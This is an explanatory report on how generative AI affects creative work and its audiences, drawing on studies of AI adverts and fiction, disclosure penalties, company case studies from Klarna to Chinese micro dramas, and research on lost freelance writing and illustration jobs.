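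According to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026), the human adverts all dated from before 2021 to ensure that nobody had used AI on them. The university calls the gap "surprisingly slim". Some viewers may have remembered the originals, and an AI advert based on a guess at somebody else's brief starts at a disadvantage. With only ten brands, one excellent advert can also move the average, and a human-made Christmas-season advert for the pet shop Chewy beat every other advert in the test.

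The best AI adverts were simple ones that presented a problem and a product that solved it, such as those for Febreze and Herbal Essences. Sora 2 did much worse with the Fiat advert, whose shot list called for rebellious humour. AI adverts told a story only 30% of the time, although Ipsos considers storytelling important to an advert's effectiveness.

### What newer models still get wrong

Some well-known flaws in AI images have mostly disappeared. In 2023 image generators garbled lettering so often that raters in the Taboola study took visible text as a sign of AI. By the end of 2025 Google's Nano Banana Pro could put readable text in a picture. Exner and colleagues also tested newer image models, which produce more human-looking pictures, according to a summary by the Technical University of Munich, though some still look much more artificial than others. A firm that wants the extra clicks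 therefore still needs someone to choose the most human-looking pictures.

AI video has become more consistent, but not reliably so. Sora 2 needed several attempts at some of the Ipsos adverts before it produced a version without unacceptable errors. A product or a face can change shape at many points in a 30-second video, and the firm's reviewer has to spend time on every failed attempt.

Long fiction was another weak point. In 2025 Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that models could not yet sustain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without human help. For *StoryScope* (2026), Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues had five newer models write stories of about 5,000 words: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. All five could write at that length, but their stories were strikingly alike.

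Russell and colleagues had an AI model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to the five models. They used AI to describe every story by 304 features, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the narrator explains its moral. A program given only features of the storytelling, not style, separated human from AI stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2% (this measure combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect). The score was about the same, 93.9%, on stories that had been through a style edit.

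The AI stories explained their themes too much and tended to have tidy plots with a single thread. The human stories had more flashbacks and left it less clear whether the main character had done the right thing. The models also differed from one another. GPT often used gossip to move the plot along, and the events in Claude's stories barely escalated. Yet all five models' stories fell into one tight cluster, while the human stories were spread much more widely.

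The comparison probably overstates the difference. An anthology editor had selected all the human stories, while the AI stories were first drafts. Five out of six stories in the collection were AI-generated, which could make human choices look rarer than they would in a bookshop. Still, the clustering is hard to dismiss, because the five models each come from a different company and all wrote from the same varied prompts.

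A test that compares two passages can't reveal that AI-written stories resemble one another, just as looking at one generated book cover can't reveal that it resembles others. Editors and prize judges, who read dozens of stories, are likely to notice the similarity first, and keen readers of a genre may notice it eventually.

Preference tests also miss factual errors. Someone can click on an advert for a kettle without checking that the stated wattage is correct. Evidence that general readers like AI prose therefore doesn't show whether a firm can publish it unchecked.

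### What a label does

The disclosure penalty is the fall in a work's rating or price when people are told that AI made it. Researchers measure it by giving the same work different labels, so that differences between works cannot affect the result.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, used two stories of about 200 words, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told some readers that the author was J. Taylor, an American writer of short fiction, and others that it was Claude. A third group saw no author's name. After excluding people who had forgotten the label or misunderstood the story, they had 254 readers.

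On a seven-point scale that combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with around 80 readers per label, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Its results are compatible with the AI label doing anything from lowering ratings by about 0.6 points to raising them by about 0.2.

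The label strongly affected how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They thought that J. Taylor had spent 148 minutes on it and Claude six. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more, including those who knew that it was by AI. Effort may impress readers, but enjoying a story may also lead them to assume that someone worked hard on it.

Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label than one with a human label, but readers who liked AI showed no such difference. An average effect near zero can therefore understate the risk to a publisher whose readers mostly dislike AI.

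Other experiments have found a penalty. In Sears and Weisberg's study, which had more than six times as many participants, people rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people judged identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped with it. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that an AI label lowered ratings even when a person had written the story. A small penalty for short fiction would fit both these results and those of Todasco and Cesare.

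The penalty was larger in the poetry experiment, where people who believed that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people who believed an AI program had. But the human label came with a poet's name, so part of the difference may be respect for a famous writer, an advantage J. Taylor did not have.

### When there is no label

Chen and colleagues found that when people have to guess who made a work, they tend to credit a person with whatever they like. In the picture test, people judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged those same pictures to be human-made 55% of the time. After adjusting for how human each picture looked and how often each person answered "human", the difference was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same whether the favourite was really human-made or AI-generated.

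People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as evidence of a human artist. The picture test can't separate these explanations, because people named their favourite after judging whether a person had made each picture. The poetry experiment found the same link between liking a work and thinking it human, even though people rated each poem before guessing its author. This weakens the idea that people simply chose a favourite from the works they had already called human, although they could have begun to suspect who wrote a poem while reading it.

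People who said they loathed AI art still chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% among its greatest admirers. Of those who loathed AI art but chose an AI picture, 80% believed a person had made it. People who loathed AI art were slightly better than everyone else at spotting AI pictures overall, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. A firm whose customers say they hate AI art can still please many of them with it if they don't find out.

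### Does dislike change what people buy?

In the NYU and Emory University study that produced the 19% result, telling people that AI had made an advert cut clicks by 31.5%. This is the clearest sign that dislike changes behaviour, and the effect is far bigger than the one labels had on ratings of short stories. One possible reason is that ignoring an advert takes no effort, so slight distaste is enough to stop people clicking.

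Most adverts don't carry such a label. Taboola's didn't, and the firms that placed them had no commercial reason to add one. In the Ipsos survey, 79% of people said companies should have to disclose their use of AI, and Ipsos warns that brands have faced angry reactions when caught hiding it. But as with the small risk of embarrassment in the illustrator example, most campaigns never face that reaction.

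More clicks also don't necessarily mean more sales. Among Taboola ads meant to sell something, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human-made ads in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. The estimate favoured AI but was imprecise. Chen and colleagues had no purchase data. Sales on an image marketplace would be a stronger test, because buyers there pay for the picture itself.

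Some people knowingly choose AI work. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that more than a third of the chatbot conversations it examined involved generating fiction, including original stories, fan fiction, roleplay and erotica. These people already used chatbots, and roleplay let them take part in the story, which a novel can't do, so each conversation was not necessarily a lost book sale. Still, any objection they had to AI fiction wasn't strong enough to stop them from using it.

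Listening figures seem to show the opposite. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that AI songs make up a third of new music uploads but less than 0.5% of listening. This may mean that people reject AI music, but it could equally mean that hardly anyone hears new songs by unknown artists. AI songs also compete with decades of older recordings. A fair comparison would be with songs uploaded the same week by unknown human artists.

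An AI song can find an audience. "Through My Soul", credited to a fictitious singer called Enlly Blue, had passed 11 million YouTube views by June 2026, according to ArtistDirect. The composer Adrian Younge thought it sounded "constructed rather than performed" and recorded a live version with his own band, which he now plays on tour.

Some popular AI adverts probably replace nobody's work, since few companies would pay a film crew to shoot a separate video for each customer. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal* describes a study of 21,000 consumers in which personalised AI videos drew more clicks than still adverts or a generic video.

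### Who is right to call it worse?

Trained readers were justified in calling AI fiction worse when 2024 models wrote it from instructions alone, and stories by 2026 models are still more alike than human ones. Ipsos' results also justify calling AI video adverts worse when they try to be funny or moving. But the average AI display advert is not worse when judged by clicks, and neither is a page of AI fiction when judged by general readers. For much commissioned work, these are the standards clients care about.

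The size of the campaign determines whether a small difference in effectiveness matters. If human adverts are 14% more effective, as Ipsos predicts for short-term sales, an AI advert delivers about 88% of the value of a human one. A firm would accept losing roughly $120 on an advert worth $1,000 to avoid a $400 fee. On a campaign worth $10 million, the loss would be about $1.2 million, enough to pay for a lot of filming.

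Even with an honest label, the firm might still choose AI over the illustrator. Suppose the AI picture in the original example would be worth as much as the illustrator's if nobody knew its origin, and the label cuts its value by the full 31.5%. It is then worth $685 and costs $45, so the firm gains $640, compared with $600 from hiring the illustrator.

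## Which companies have replaced creative workers, and what happened next?

Some companies have replaced creative workers with AI and continued for years, while others withdrew the AI-made work within days. Companies have admitted some of these replacements and reporters have documented others, but for a few the only evidence is workers' accounts. A company's admission is good evidence that it replaced people, but much weaker evidence of how much it saved.

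### Klarna's marketing

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that AI was saving it about $10 million a year, according to Finextra's *AI helps Klarna cut marketing agency spend by 25%*. Of this, $6 million came from making images with tools such as Midjourney and DALL·E, and the other $4 million from spending a quarter less on outside suppliers, including translation, production and social media agencies. Klarna also said it used AI for 80% of its copywriting.

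Klarna's sales and marketing spending fell by 11% in the first quarter of 2024. The company credited AI with 37% of that saving, or about 4% of the budget, so most of the fall had other causes. Klarna counted the whole reduction in spending on outside suppliers as a saving from AI, though a company can drop an agency for other reasons.

In those three months Klarna generated more than 1,000 images and saved $1.5 million on image production, or up to $1,500 per image. It cut the time to produce an image from six weeks to seven days, including checks on quality, brand consistency and legal compliance. Many of these pictures probably replaced nobody's work. Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, said bespoke pictures for occasions such as Valentine's Day would once have been very costly. He also said Klarna no longer needed stock images, which is a loss to the photographers who sell them.

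Klarna kept using AI-generated pictures, and in February 2025 it still claimed savings of about $10 million a year on marketing, according to Fortune (2025). The pictures appear beside products in an app and on a website, and they caused far less anger than AI Christmas adverts did.

Klarna's often-cited regret over replacing workers with AI concerned customer service rather than creative work. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, blamed too much focus on cost for "lower quality" and wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. At that point, the rehiring involved only two freelance agents in a pilot scheme. A spokesperson said that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing most employees who left.

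*Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reported that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, according to the research firm Forrester. Forrester expects companies to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower wages. These figures cover all kinds of jobs, not just creative ones, and the second is a forecast. A company that wants to use human illustrators again can also commission work without rehiring anyone, which would not count as reversing a layoff.

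### Duolingo's contractors

In an April 2025 memo, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning app Duolingo, said that the company would "gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Duolingo had already used AI to replace a slow, manual process for creating lessons. According to Fortune, von Ahn told employees that the company would rather "take occasional small hits on quality than move slowly and miss the moment".

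Von Ahn emphasised speed more than wages. He wrote that without AI it would take decades to produce enough content for more learners. If so, most of the new lessons did not replace human work, because Duolingo would otherwise not have paid people to write them until years later. The contractors who had been writing lessons by hand still lost work.

After an angry public response, Duolingo said that its quality standards kept its lessons safe, accurate and in line with the CEFR, an international scale of language ability, Fortune reported in May 2025. That August, von Ahn conceded that the memo had lacked context. He said that Duolingo had never laid off full-time staff and did not plan to, but that the number of contractors would go up and down with its needs, according to Fortune. The memo had not threatened full-time staff, and von Ahn did not promise contractors their work back.

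It is hard to tell whether Duolingo's lessons got worse. One user, Roepel (2026), in *I Ditched Duolingo For A Simple Reason*, found the app less useful after it began using AI to create lessons, but also complained that Duolingo had put more features behind a paywall. Duolingo's market value fell from $16.8 billion in August 2025 to $5.7 billion in July 2026 (Javed, 2026, *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI*). The lessons may have had little to do with that fall, since investors could equally have worried that people would practise languages with a chatbot instead.

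### Two Christmas adverts

Coca-Cola remade its 1995 advert "Holidays Are Coming" with generative AI in 2024 and released an improved version in November 2025. The Decoder's *Coca-Cola once again turns to AI* reports that the company's marketing chief, Manolo Arroyo, said the 2025 film was cheaper than a traditional one and took about a month instead of a year.

Around 100 people worked on Coca-Cola's AI Christmas campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Futurism's *Santa Pause*. Coca-Cola's own film about the production emphasised how few people it had needed. TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* recounts that five AI specialists sorted through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days. The saving in labour was much smaller than that figure of five suggests, given the size of the whole campaign.

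Critics and test audiences disagreed sharply about the result. Futurism called it "crummy looking" and complained that the shots were disjointed. Yet viewers who were not told about the AI gave Coca-Cola's AI adverts 5.9 out of 6 in tests by the research company System1, according to Forrester's *Coca-Cola's AI-Generated Holiday Ads Approach A Creative Tipping Point*. Forrester thinks few other brands could manage this, because Coca-Cola has spent a century associating itself with Christmas. The score may partly reflect viewers' affection for Coca-Cola's red trucks.

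Islam ElDessouky, a Coca-Cola vice president, dismissed the criticism as "noise" in an interview with Food Dive. He called the advert one of the company's "top-tested ads in history" and said that most people do not look behind the technology. He said Coca-Cola would "keep going at it" because the business results were good.

A year later, Coca-Cola made its American Christmas advert, "Enjoy Joy", without AI. It shows families and friends cooking and eating together. Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) attributes the change to the public's lukewarm response to the previous two years' adverts, and Kelly's *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (2026) links it to the backlash. These explanations come from the trade press. In the statement that Reason Why quotes, a Coca-Cola executive talked about traditions and surprises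 and did not mention AI.

Coca-Cola had not given up on AI adverts. Only weeks earlier, its Fanta brand had released one for Halloween, which Foley (2026) panned in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show*. The company had also hedged in 2025 by running a traditional Christmas advert alongside the AI one. It seems to have judged AI a poor fit for its most cherished advert.

McDonald's Netherlands retreated much faster. In December 2025 it released a 45-second AI film about Christmas going wrong. It removed the film three days later and called the episode "an important learning", according to The New Daily's *McDonald’s drops ‘creepy’ AI Christmas ad after viewer backlash* (2025).

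AI was only part of the problem. The film called Christmas "the most terrible time of the year", and one widely shared complaint objected to its cynicism, its look and its use of AI. McDonald's said in a statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2025) that for many guests this was "the most wonderful time of the year". The reaction therefore doesn't show whether viewers would have accepted a cheerful AI film or rejected a gloomy one with real actors.

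Melanie Bridge, chief executive of The Sweetshop Films, which produced the film, said ten people had worked on it full-time for five weeks, far more hours than a traditional shoot would take. Elsewhere, the company describes seven weeks of work by up to ten specialists and thousands of takes. Emlyn Davies, from another production company, replied that ten people was a tiny number compared with a live-action shoot, and asked about the actors and the choir.

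Bridge and Davies could both be right. Ten people working 40 hours a week for five weeks put in 2,000 hours, the same as 100 people working two and a half eight-hour days. The amount of work may hardly change, but it moves from actors and camera crews to people who can operate AI tools. Bridge also said the script was written for AI because live-action filming would have been expensive, according to IBTimes UK's *McDonald's Unveils AI Christmas Ad*. Without AI, McDonald's would presumably have filmed something simpler with a few actors.

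### Chinese micro dramas

AI has replaced creative workers fastest in Chinese micro dramas, which are serials with very short episodes made for phones. More than 95% of those released in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-generated, up from almost none a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI is rewriting China’s filmmaking rulebook, but the script isn’t finished* (2026). Government figures in *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) show about 1,600 new AI dramas a day in the first half of the year.

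A share of new releases exaggerates how much work actors have lost. Even if human crews had kept making as many dramas as before, enough AI dramas could have pushed the human-made share below 5%. As with AI songs on Apple Music, a large share of new releases need not mean a large share of the audience. Some of the new dramas also come from people who could not have afforded to hire a cast. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) describes *The Inverse Zone*, a monster thriller made by three people. Each of its first three episodes received more than a million likes, and one of its makers said that live-action filming had been too expensive for small teams.

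Even so, the actors' accounts and the pay figures show that much of the change is substitution. Oksana, a 26-year-old actor, used to be booked back to back, but many of the companies she worked with no longer film real people. By July 2026 pay had fallen by more than 50% for leading actors and by more than 80% on average for mid-tier ones, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Chen (2026) reports these figures in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*, which also describes actors who now play martial arts heroes for tourists. Chen also mentions shrinking investment, so AI may not account for all of the fall in pay.

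Film crews are shrinking too. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes former animators, cinematographers and visual effects artists helping to build systems that write, storyboard, generate and revise dramas. They still have jobs, but their work could leave fewer jobs for others with the same skills.

Many viewers like the AI dramas. One of them, Oksana, calls them "truly good" and falls asleep listening to them. Li Xiaolong, a young actor interviewed in China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026), thinks viewers of short dramas may care mainly about the plot, so an AI performer is adequate if its expressions suit the story. Producers can also change a performance by rewriting a prompt instead of filming again. AI performers have spread to Chinese advertising, and Li says even day jobs paying over 1,000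 yuan ($150) have become hard to get.

The Chinese government has started to push back. In November 2026 the broadcasting regulator repeated its support for live-action dramas and told platforms to have people review all content before release (Jiang, 2026, *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas*). It also promised action against AI-assisted plagiarism and the use of people's faces and voices without permission. These measures don't ban AI actors or require studios to hire human ones.

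### Articles, dubs and game art

In journalism, the main problem was factual errors. The technology site CNET began publishing AI-written personal finance explainers in November 2022. After reporters drew attention to them the following January, CNET paused the project, reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41. One said that $10,000 in a savings account paying 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, when the correct figure is $300. CNET had said that its editors checked every article before publication.

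The evidence about Sports Illustrated is less clear. Its use of fake authors is well documented, but whether AI took work from writers remains disputed. In November 2023 reporters found product reviews on its website by authors who did not seem to exist, including one whose portrait was for sale on a site that sold AI-generated faces. Unnamed people involved said that AI had written some of the articles too. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, replied that the reviews came from an outside supplier, AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that people wrote them under pen names. The Arena Group removed the reviews and ended the partnership.

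In 2025 Amazon said it would try AI-aided dubbing on titles that would not otherwise be dubbed. Late that year it released English AI dubs of several Japanese animated series and films on Prime Video, including *Banana Fish*. Viewers and voice actors mocked the flat delivery, and Amazon withdrew the dubs within days. *Banana Fish* had never had an English dub, so Amazon had not replaced an existing performance. But fans had wanted an English dub for years, and voice actors could reasonably fear that a free AI version would end any chance of a paid job.

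The games publisher Activision has kept using AI despite similar mockery. Players of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* spotted a zombie Santa who seemed to have six fingers on one hand, and in early 2025 Activision disclosed on the game's page on the online shop Steam that it had used generative AI to help make some of the content. That November, players complained again about art that looked AI-generated in the next game, *Black Ops 7*. Activision answered that it used AI tools to support its teams and that people still led the creative process.

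The claim that Activision replaced artists with AI rests mainly on workers' accounts. In 2024, Wired cited an artist there who said the company had laid off many of its 2D artists and made the remaining concept artists use AI. But Microsoft had just bought Activision and was cutting 1,900 jobs across its games business, so some of those artists might have lost their jobs even without AI.

### Why companies exaggerate or hide their use of AI

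Companies have good reasons to exaggerate what AI does for them. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna told investors that AI was transforming its costs. Its revenue had grown by 104% since late 2022 while its workforce had shrunk by 49%. Investors like growth with fewer staff much more when it comes from a technology that will keep improving than when it comes from a hiring freeze.

For a time, a hiring freeze accounted for almost all of Klarna's reduction in staff. The company stopped hiring in late 2023, when it had about 4,500 employees, and about 20% of its staff left each year. A year without replacing them would have left about 3,600 employees, close to the 3,500 it reported. AI may well have helped the remaining staff cope, but it's impossible to tell from the headcount alone how much of the departed employees' work AI did.

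Fear of falling behind also encourages companies to adopt AI early. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, which Ivanova cites, 64% said it led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return. Executives who have told shareholders about an AI strategy have little reason to publicise the projects that fell short.

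Customers, by contrast, give companies a reason to play down their use of AI. After the Duolingo memo, Fortune observed that "AI-first" appeals much more to investors and managers than to most other people. A company may therefore boast about AI to shareholders and say nothing about it to customers. Von Ahn's memo caused trouble partly because he posted it on LinkedIn, where both groups could read it.

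Media companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet about their use of AI. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, argues that they do so both to avoid a backlash and to protect their copyrights, and thinks copyright matters more financially. A studio that advertises how little people contributed to a film gives rivals a legal argument for copying it.

The companies behind the two Christmas adverts described the work differently depending on their intended audience. Coca-Cola, presenting itself as an innovator, said five specialists had worked for a month. The Sweetshop said ten people had hardly slept for seven weeks, because it was defending its craft against accusations of laziness. Both accounts describe teams that generated thousands of clips and then spent weeks selecting and repairing them.

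These incentives distort the list of known cases, which is made up of companies that boasted about replacing creative workers or were caught doing it. A retailer that quietly stopped buying illustrations, got adequate pictures and received no complaints would not appear on the list. Replacement therefore probably succeeds more often than it does in the well-known cases, especially in routine commissioned work.

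### What separates the successes from the reversals

| Case | Evidence that AI replaced people | Could the audience tell? | What happened to the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna's images and copy | Admitted | Rarely | Kept |
| Duolingo's lessons | Admitted | Yes, after the memo | Kept, with a softer message |
| Coca-Cola's Christmas adverts | AI use admitted; critics alleged lost work | Yes, from publicity | Dropped in the US in 2026, but used for Fanta |
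| McDonald's Netherlands advert | AI use admitted; a rival producer alleged lost work | Yes | Withdrawn after three days |
| Chinese micro dramas | Documented by reporters, with actors' accounts | Usually | Expanded |
| CNET's explainers | AI use admitted; lost work unclear | Only if they checked the byline | Paused |
| Sports Illustrated's reviews | Alleged by insiders, denied by the supplier | No, until reporters investigated | Removed |
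| Amazon's anime dubs | AI use admitted; voice actors feared lost work | Yes | English dubs withdrawn |
| Activision's game art | AI use admitted; workers alleged layoffs | Sometimes | Kept |

Visibility explains many of the reversals. Hardly anyone wonders who made a picture in a payments app, but millions of people watch a famous Christmas advert, and journalists write about how it was made. People learned from that coverage that Coca-Cola's advert was made with AI, much as they would have from a label. System1's viewers, who saw the film without the coverage, loved it. Companies can also profit from the dislike of AI. In November 2026 Levi's released a clay-animation Christmas campaign that celebrated handmade craft (Karlovitch, 2026, *Levi’s claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft amid AI bloat*).

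But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese micro dramas are openly artificial and very popular. Their viewers choose to watch and can easily swipe to another drama. A Christmas advert also reaches people who didn't choose to watch it, including people who hate AI. Expectations differ too. Coca-Cola's and McDonald's viewers could compare the new adverts with decades of warm, human ones, and anime fans were used to skilled voice acting. Someone who opens a monster drama on the bus probably expects less.

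A backlash doesn't prove that an advert failed commercially. ElDessouky said that Coca-Cola's AI film did well on measures linked to sales, and McDonald's withdrew its film too soon to learn much about its effect. Both companies were responding to people who complained, who may not resemble their customers. A large brand may still drop a profitable advert if the anger could harm its reputation after the campaign ends.

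Mistakes matter more in journalism than in entertainment. An error about interest could lead a reader to make a bad decision, while a monster with the wrong number of teeth harms nobody. CNET depends on readers trusting its advice, so each error also made its other articles less valuable. Duolingo falls between the two. Learners can't easily recognise a wrong translation, so mistakes may do harm without causing many complaints.

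Human checking helps with only some problems. Klarna's reviewers needed to spot only obvious faults, and they could reject a poor image before the public saw it. CNET's editors had a harder job because false numbers are easy to miss in fluent prose, and they missed errors in more than half of the articles. Coca-Cola and McDonald's had specialists examine thousands of clips, but checking could not satisfy viewers who objected to AI itself.

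Checking can still be affordable on a huge scale. If each new Chinese micro drama lasted 90 minutes in total, watching all 1,600 released in a day would take 2,400 hours, or 300 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small workforce for a national industry, and far fewer jobs than actors and crews have lost.

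## How much freelance work have writers and illustrators lost?

Job postings on freelance platforms are a better guide to how much freelance work has been lost than cases like Klarna's, which reveal little about it. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, clients were posting roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer writing jobs than researchers would have expected without it, and writing work has declined further since. Illustrators have lost work too, but the evidence on how much is more limited.

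### The first estimates

Freelance platforms react early to new technology. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, attributes this to high turnover and little regulation. Clients who have no contract to honour can stop hiring freelancers soon after trying ChatGPT.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compares writers, copy-editors and proofreaders with freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less, using difference-in-differences. After ChatGPT's release, the writing group started 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than expected from the comparison group's trend. The paper repeats the analysis for designers, image editors and artists, starting from April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL·E 2. They started 2.1% fewer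 jobs and also earned 5.2% less.

Two groups suffered similar losses at different times, which makes it harder to blame a slump in one trade. But the data begin in January 2022, which leaves only about four months before the period counted as the AI era to check whether designers' work had been following the same trend as other freelancers' work. Few clients could use an image generator in the spring of 2022, so including those months in the AI era probably makes the effect look smaller.

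The 2% figure is also easy to misread. Hui and colleagues found that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level. Writers who did get work took 4.7% fewer jobs. If a tenth fewer people find work and each of them does 4.7% less of it, the total number of jobs falls by about 14%:

1 − (0.90 × 0.953) = 0.14

The gap between 2% and 14% comes from how the researchers handled months in which a freelancer started no jobs. Zero has no logarithm, so they used a substitute called the inverse hyperbolic sine. It behaves like a logarithm for large numbers, but changes in it can't be read as percentages when the numbers are near zero, and most of these freelancers started no job in most months. Hui and colleagues report that the results generally held up under other methods, so the direction of the change is fairly secure. The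 2% is probably too low, though the 14% is only a rough calculation.

Freelancers with higher past earnings, better reviews or more experience seem to have lost at least as much as everyone else, and possibly more. In the journal article, the researchers call the evidence for larger losses suggestive, since many of the estimates were not statistically significant. Their later Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, is much firmer and describes skilled freelancers as disproportionately affected.

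One explanation is that AI helps weaker freelancers produce work nearly as good as the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a strong record. Top freelancers charged more, too, and did not cut their prices much. The loss may also only look larger among successful freelancers, because someone who used to get a job every month can lose far more jobs than someone who got one a year, even if both lose the same percentage.

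### Counting postings instead of people

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) compared postings for freelance work that AI could easily automate with postings for work that depended more on manual skills. It used 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to the more manual work. Postings for image work fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

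The 21% drop covers both writing and programming jobs. Writing jobs fell the most, so the drop for writers alone was presumably larger. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* also reports that competition among freelancers increased as jobs became scarcer.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided the work more finely. They took more than three million postings from a large platform, dated January 2021 to September 2023, and grouped them by the skills clients had asked for. This produced 116 clusters, such as blog writing or German translation. With help from GPT-4o, the researchers then sorted the clusters according to what ChatGPT could do when it first came out:

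- Substitutable (12 clusters): a non-expert with a language model could do the job about as well as an expert.
- Complementary (59 clusters): the job still needed an expert, but the model could at least halve the time it took.
- Unaffected (45 clusters): the model gave only limited help.

Postings for types of freelance work that AI can replace fell by 25% relative to unaffected types. The fall was 59% for writing "About Us" pages, 52% for property writing and 23% for translation between Western European languages.

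The number of these jobs posted fell by only 7%, but postings in the average unaffected cluster rose by about 17%, so most of the estimated 25% loss is growth that didn't happen. If a platform had 100 writing jobs and was expected to reach 117 but fell to 93, it would have about a fifth fewer than expected. The researchers' estimate is slightly higher, probably because their method gives a small cluster as much weight as a large one.

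Postings fell most for short jobs. Among substitutable jobs that clients expected to last up to three weeks, they fell by about 25%. For those expected to last 18 to 52 weeks, the estimated fall was 6% and not statistically significant. A client who needs one "About Us" page can paste the details into ChatGPT, but a freelancer hired for six months probably also attends meetings and learns how the company likes things done.

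The study also fits Hui and colleagues' finding that experience gave freelancers little protection. Postings for work that AI could replace fell by about 26% when they asked for experienced freelancers and 17% when they asked for novices, although the difference could be due to chance.

Teutloff and colleagues can't show how much work illustrators lost, because they put illustration and graphic design in the comparison group, which they treated as unaffected. This made sense for a study of ChatGPT, which could not generate images in November 2022, but Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were already available. If image generators were reducing postings for illustrators by then, the comparison group was also losing work to AI, and the true loss for writers was larger than 25%.

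### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Time after ChatGPT's release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs and earnings per freelancer | Freelancers in less affected occupations | 5 months | Jobs down 2%, earnings down 5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Postings for writing and coding | Postings for manual-intensive work | 8 months | Down 21% |
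| Teutloff and colleagues | Postings for substitutable work, mostly writing and translation | Postings for unaffected work | 10 months | Down 25% |

A fall in job postings need not reduce the work each freelancer gets by the same proportion, because some freelancers leave. If 500 writers share 1,000 jobs, and AI cuts the jobs to 800 while 100 writers close their accounts, the remaining 400 still have two jobs each. Postings would be down 20%, but the work histories of those who stayed would show no loss. Hui and colleagues collected their profiles in April 2023 and could not see accounts that had closed before then, so their study misses some of the people who were hit hardest.

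*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research by Yiu and colleagues in which freelancers bid on fewer jobs after generative AI arrived, applied for different kinds of work and in some cases left the platform. But *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that the supply of labour fell by less than demand, so there were more bids for each job.

Job postings also don't show how many freelancers were hired, because clients sometimes advertise a job and never fill it. If the postings that disappeared were mostly ones clients were unlikely to fill, freelancers lost less than 21% of their work. Earnings are closer to what freelancers care about, but Hui and colleagues saw only what people earned on Upwork. A writer who moved a good client off the platform would appear to have lost that income.

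The losses were still growing when Hui and colleagues' data ended. All three studies stop in 2023, when GPT-4 was new and many clients had barely tried the tools, so their results are best read as early measurements.

### Upwork's postings up to 2026

Chin and colleagues extend the evidence to June 2026. Three of the six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. OpenAI sells the software that may be replacing freelancers, and Upwork needs clients and freelancers to believe its marketplace has a future, so both companies would benefit from a finding that AI is reorganising freelance work rather than destroying it. The authors also chose which figures to publish, but nobody outside the two companies could have made this comparison.

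They sorted ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into the categories Upwork uses for jobs. About 37,000 remained after they excluded schoolwork and conversations that were unclear or fitted no category. Content writing, which includes blogs, articles and scripts, made up 14.5% of the conversations but only about 1.3% of Upwork's postings in the first half of 2026.

| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork postings, early 2026 | Change in Upwork share over a year (percentage points) |
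|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −0.57 |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.4% | −0.10 |
| Art and illustration | 5.9% | 1.1% | −0.14 |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.5% | −0.14 |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +1.38 |

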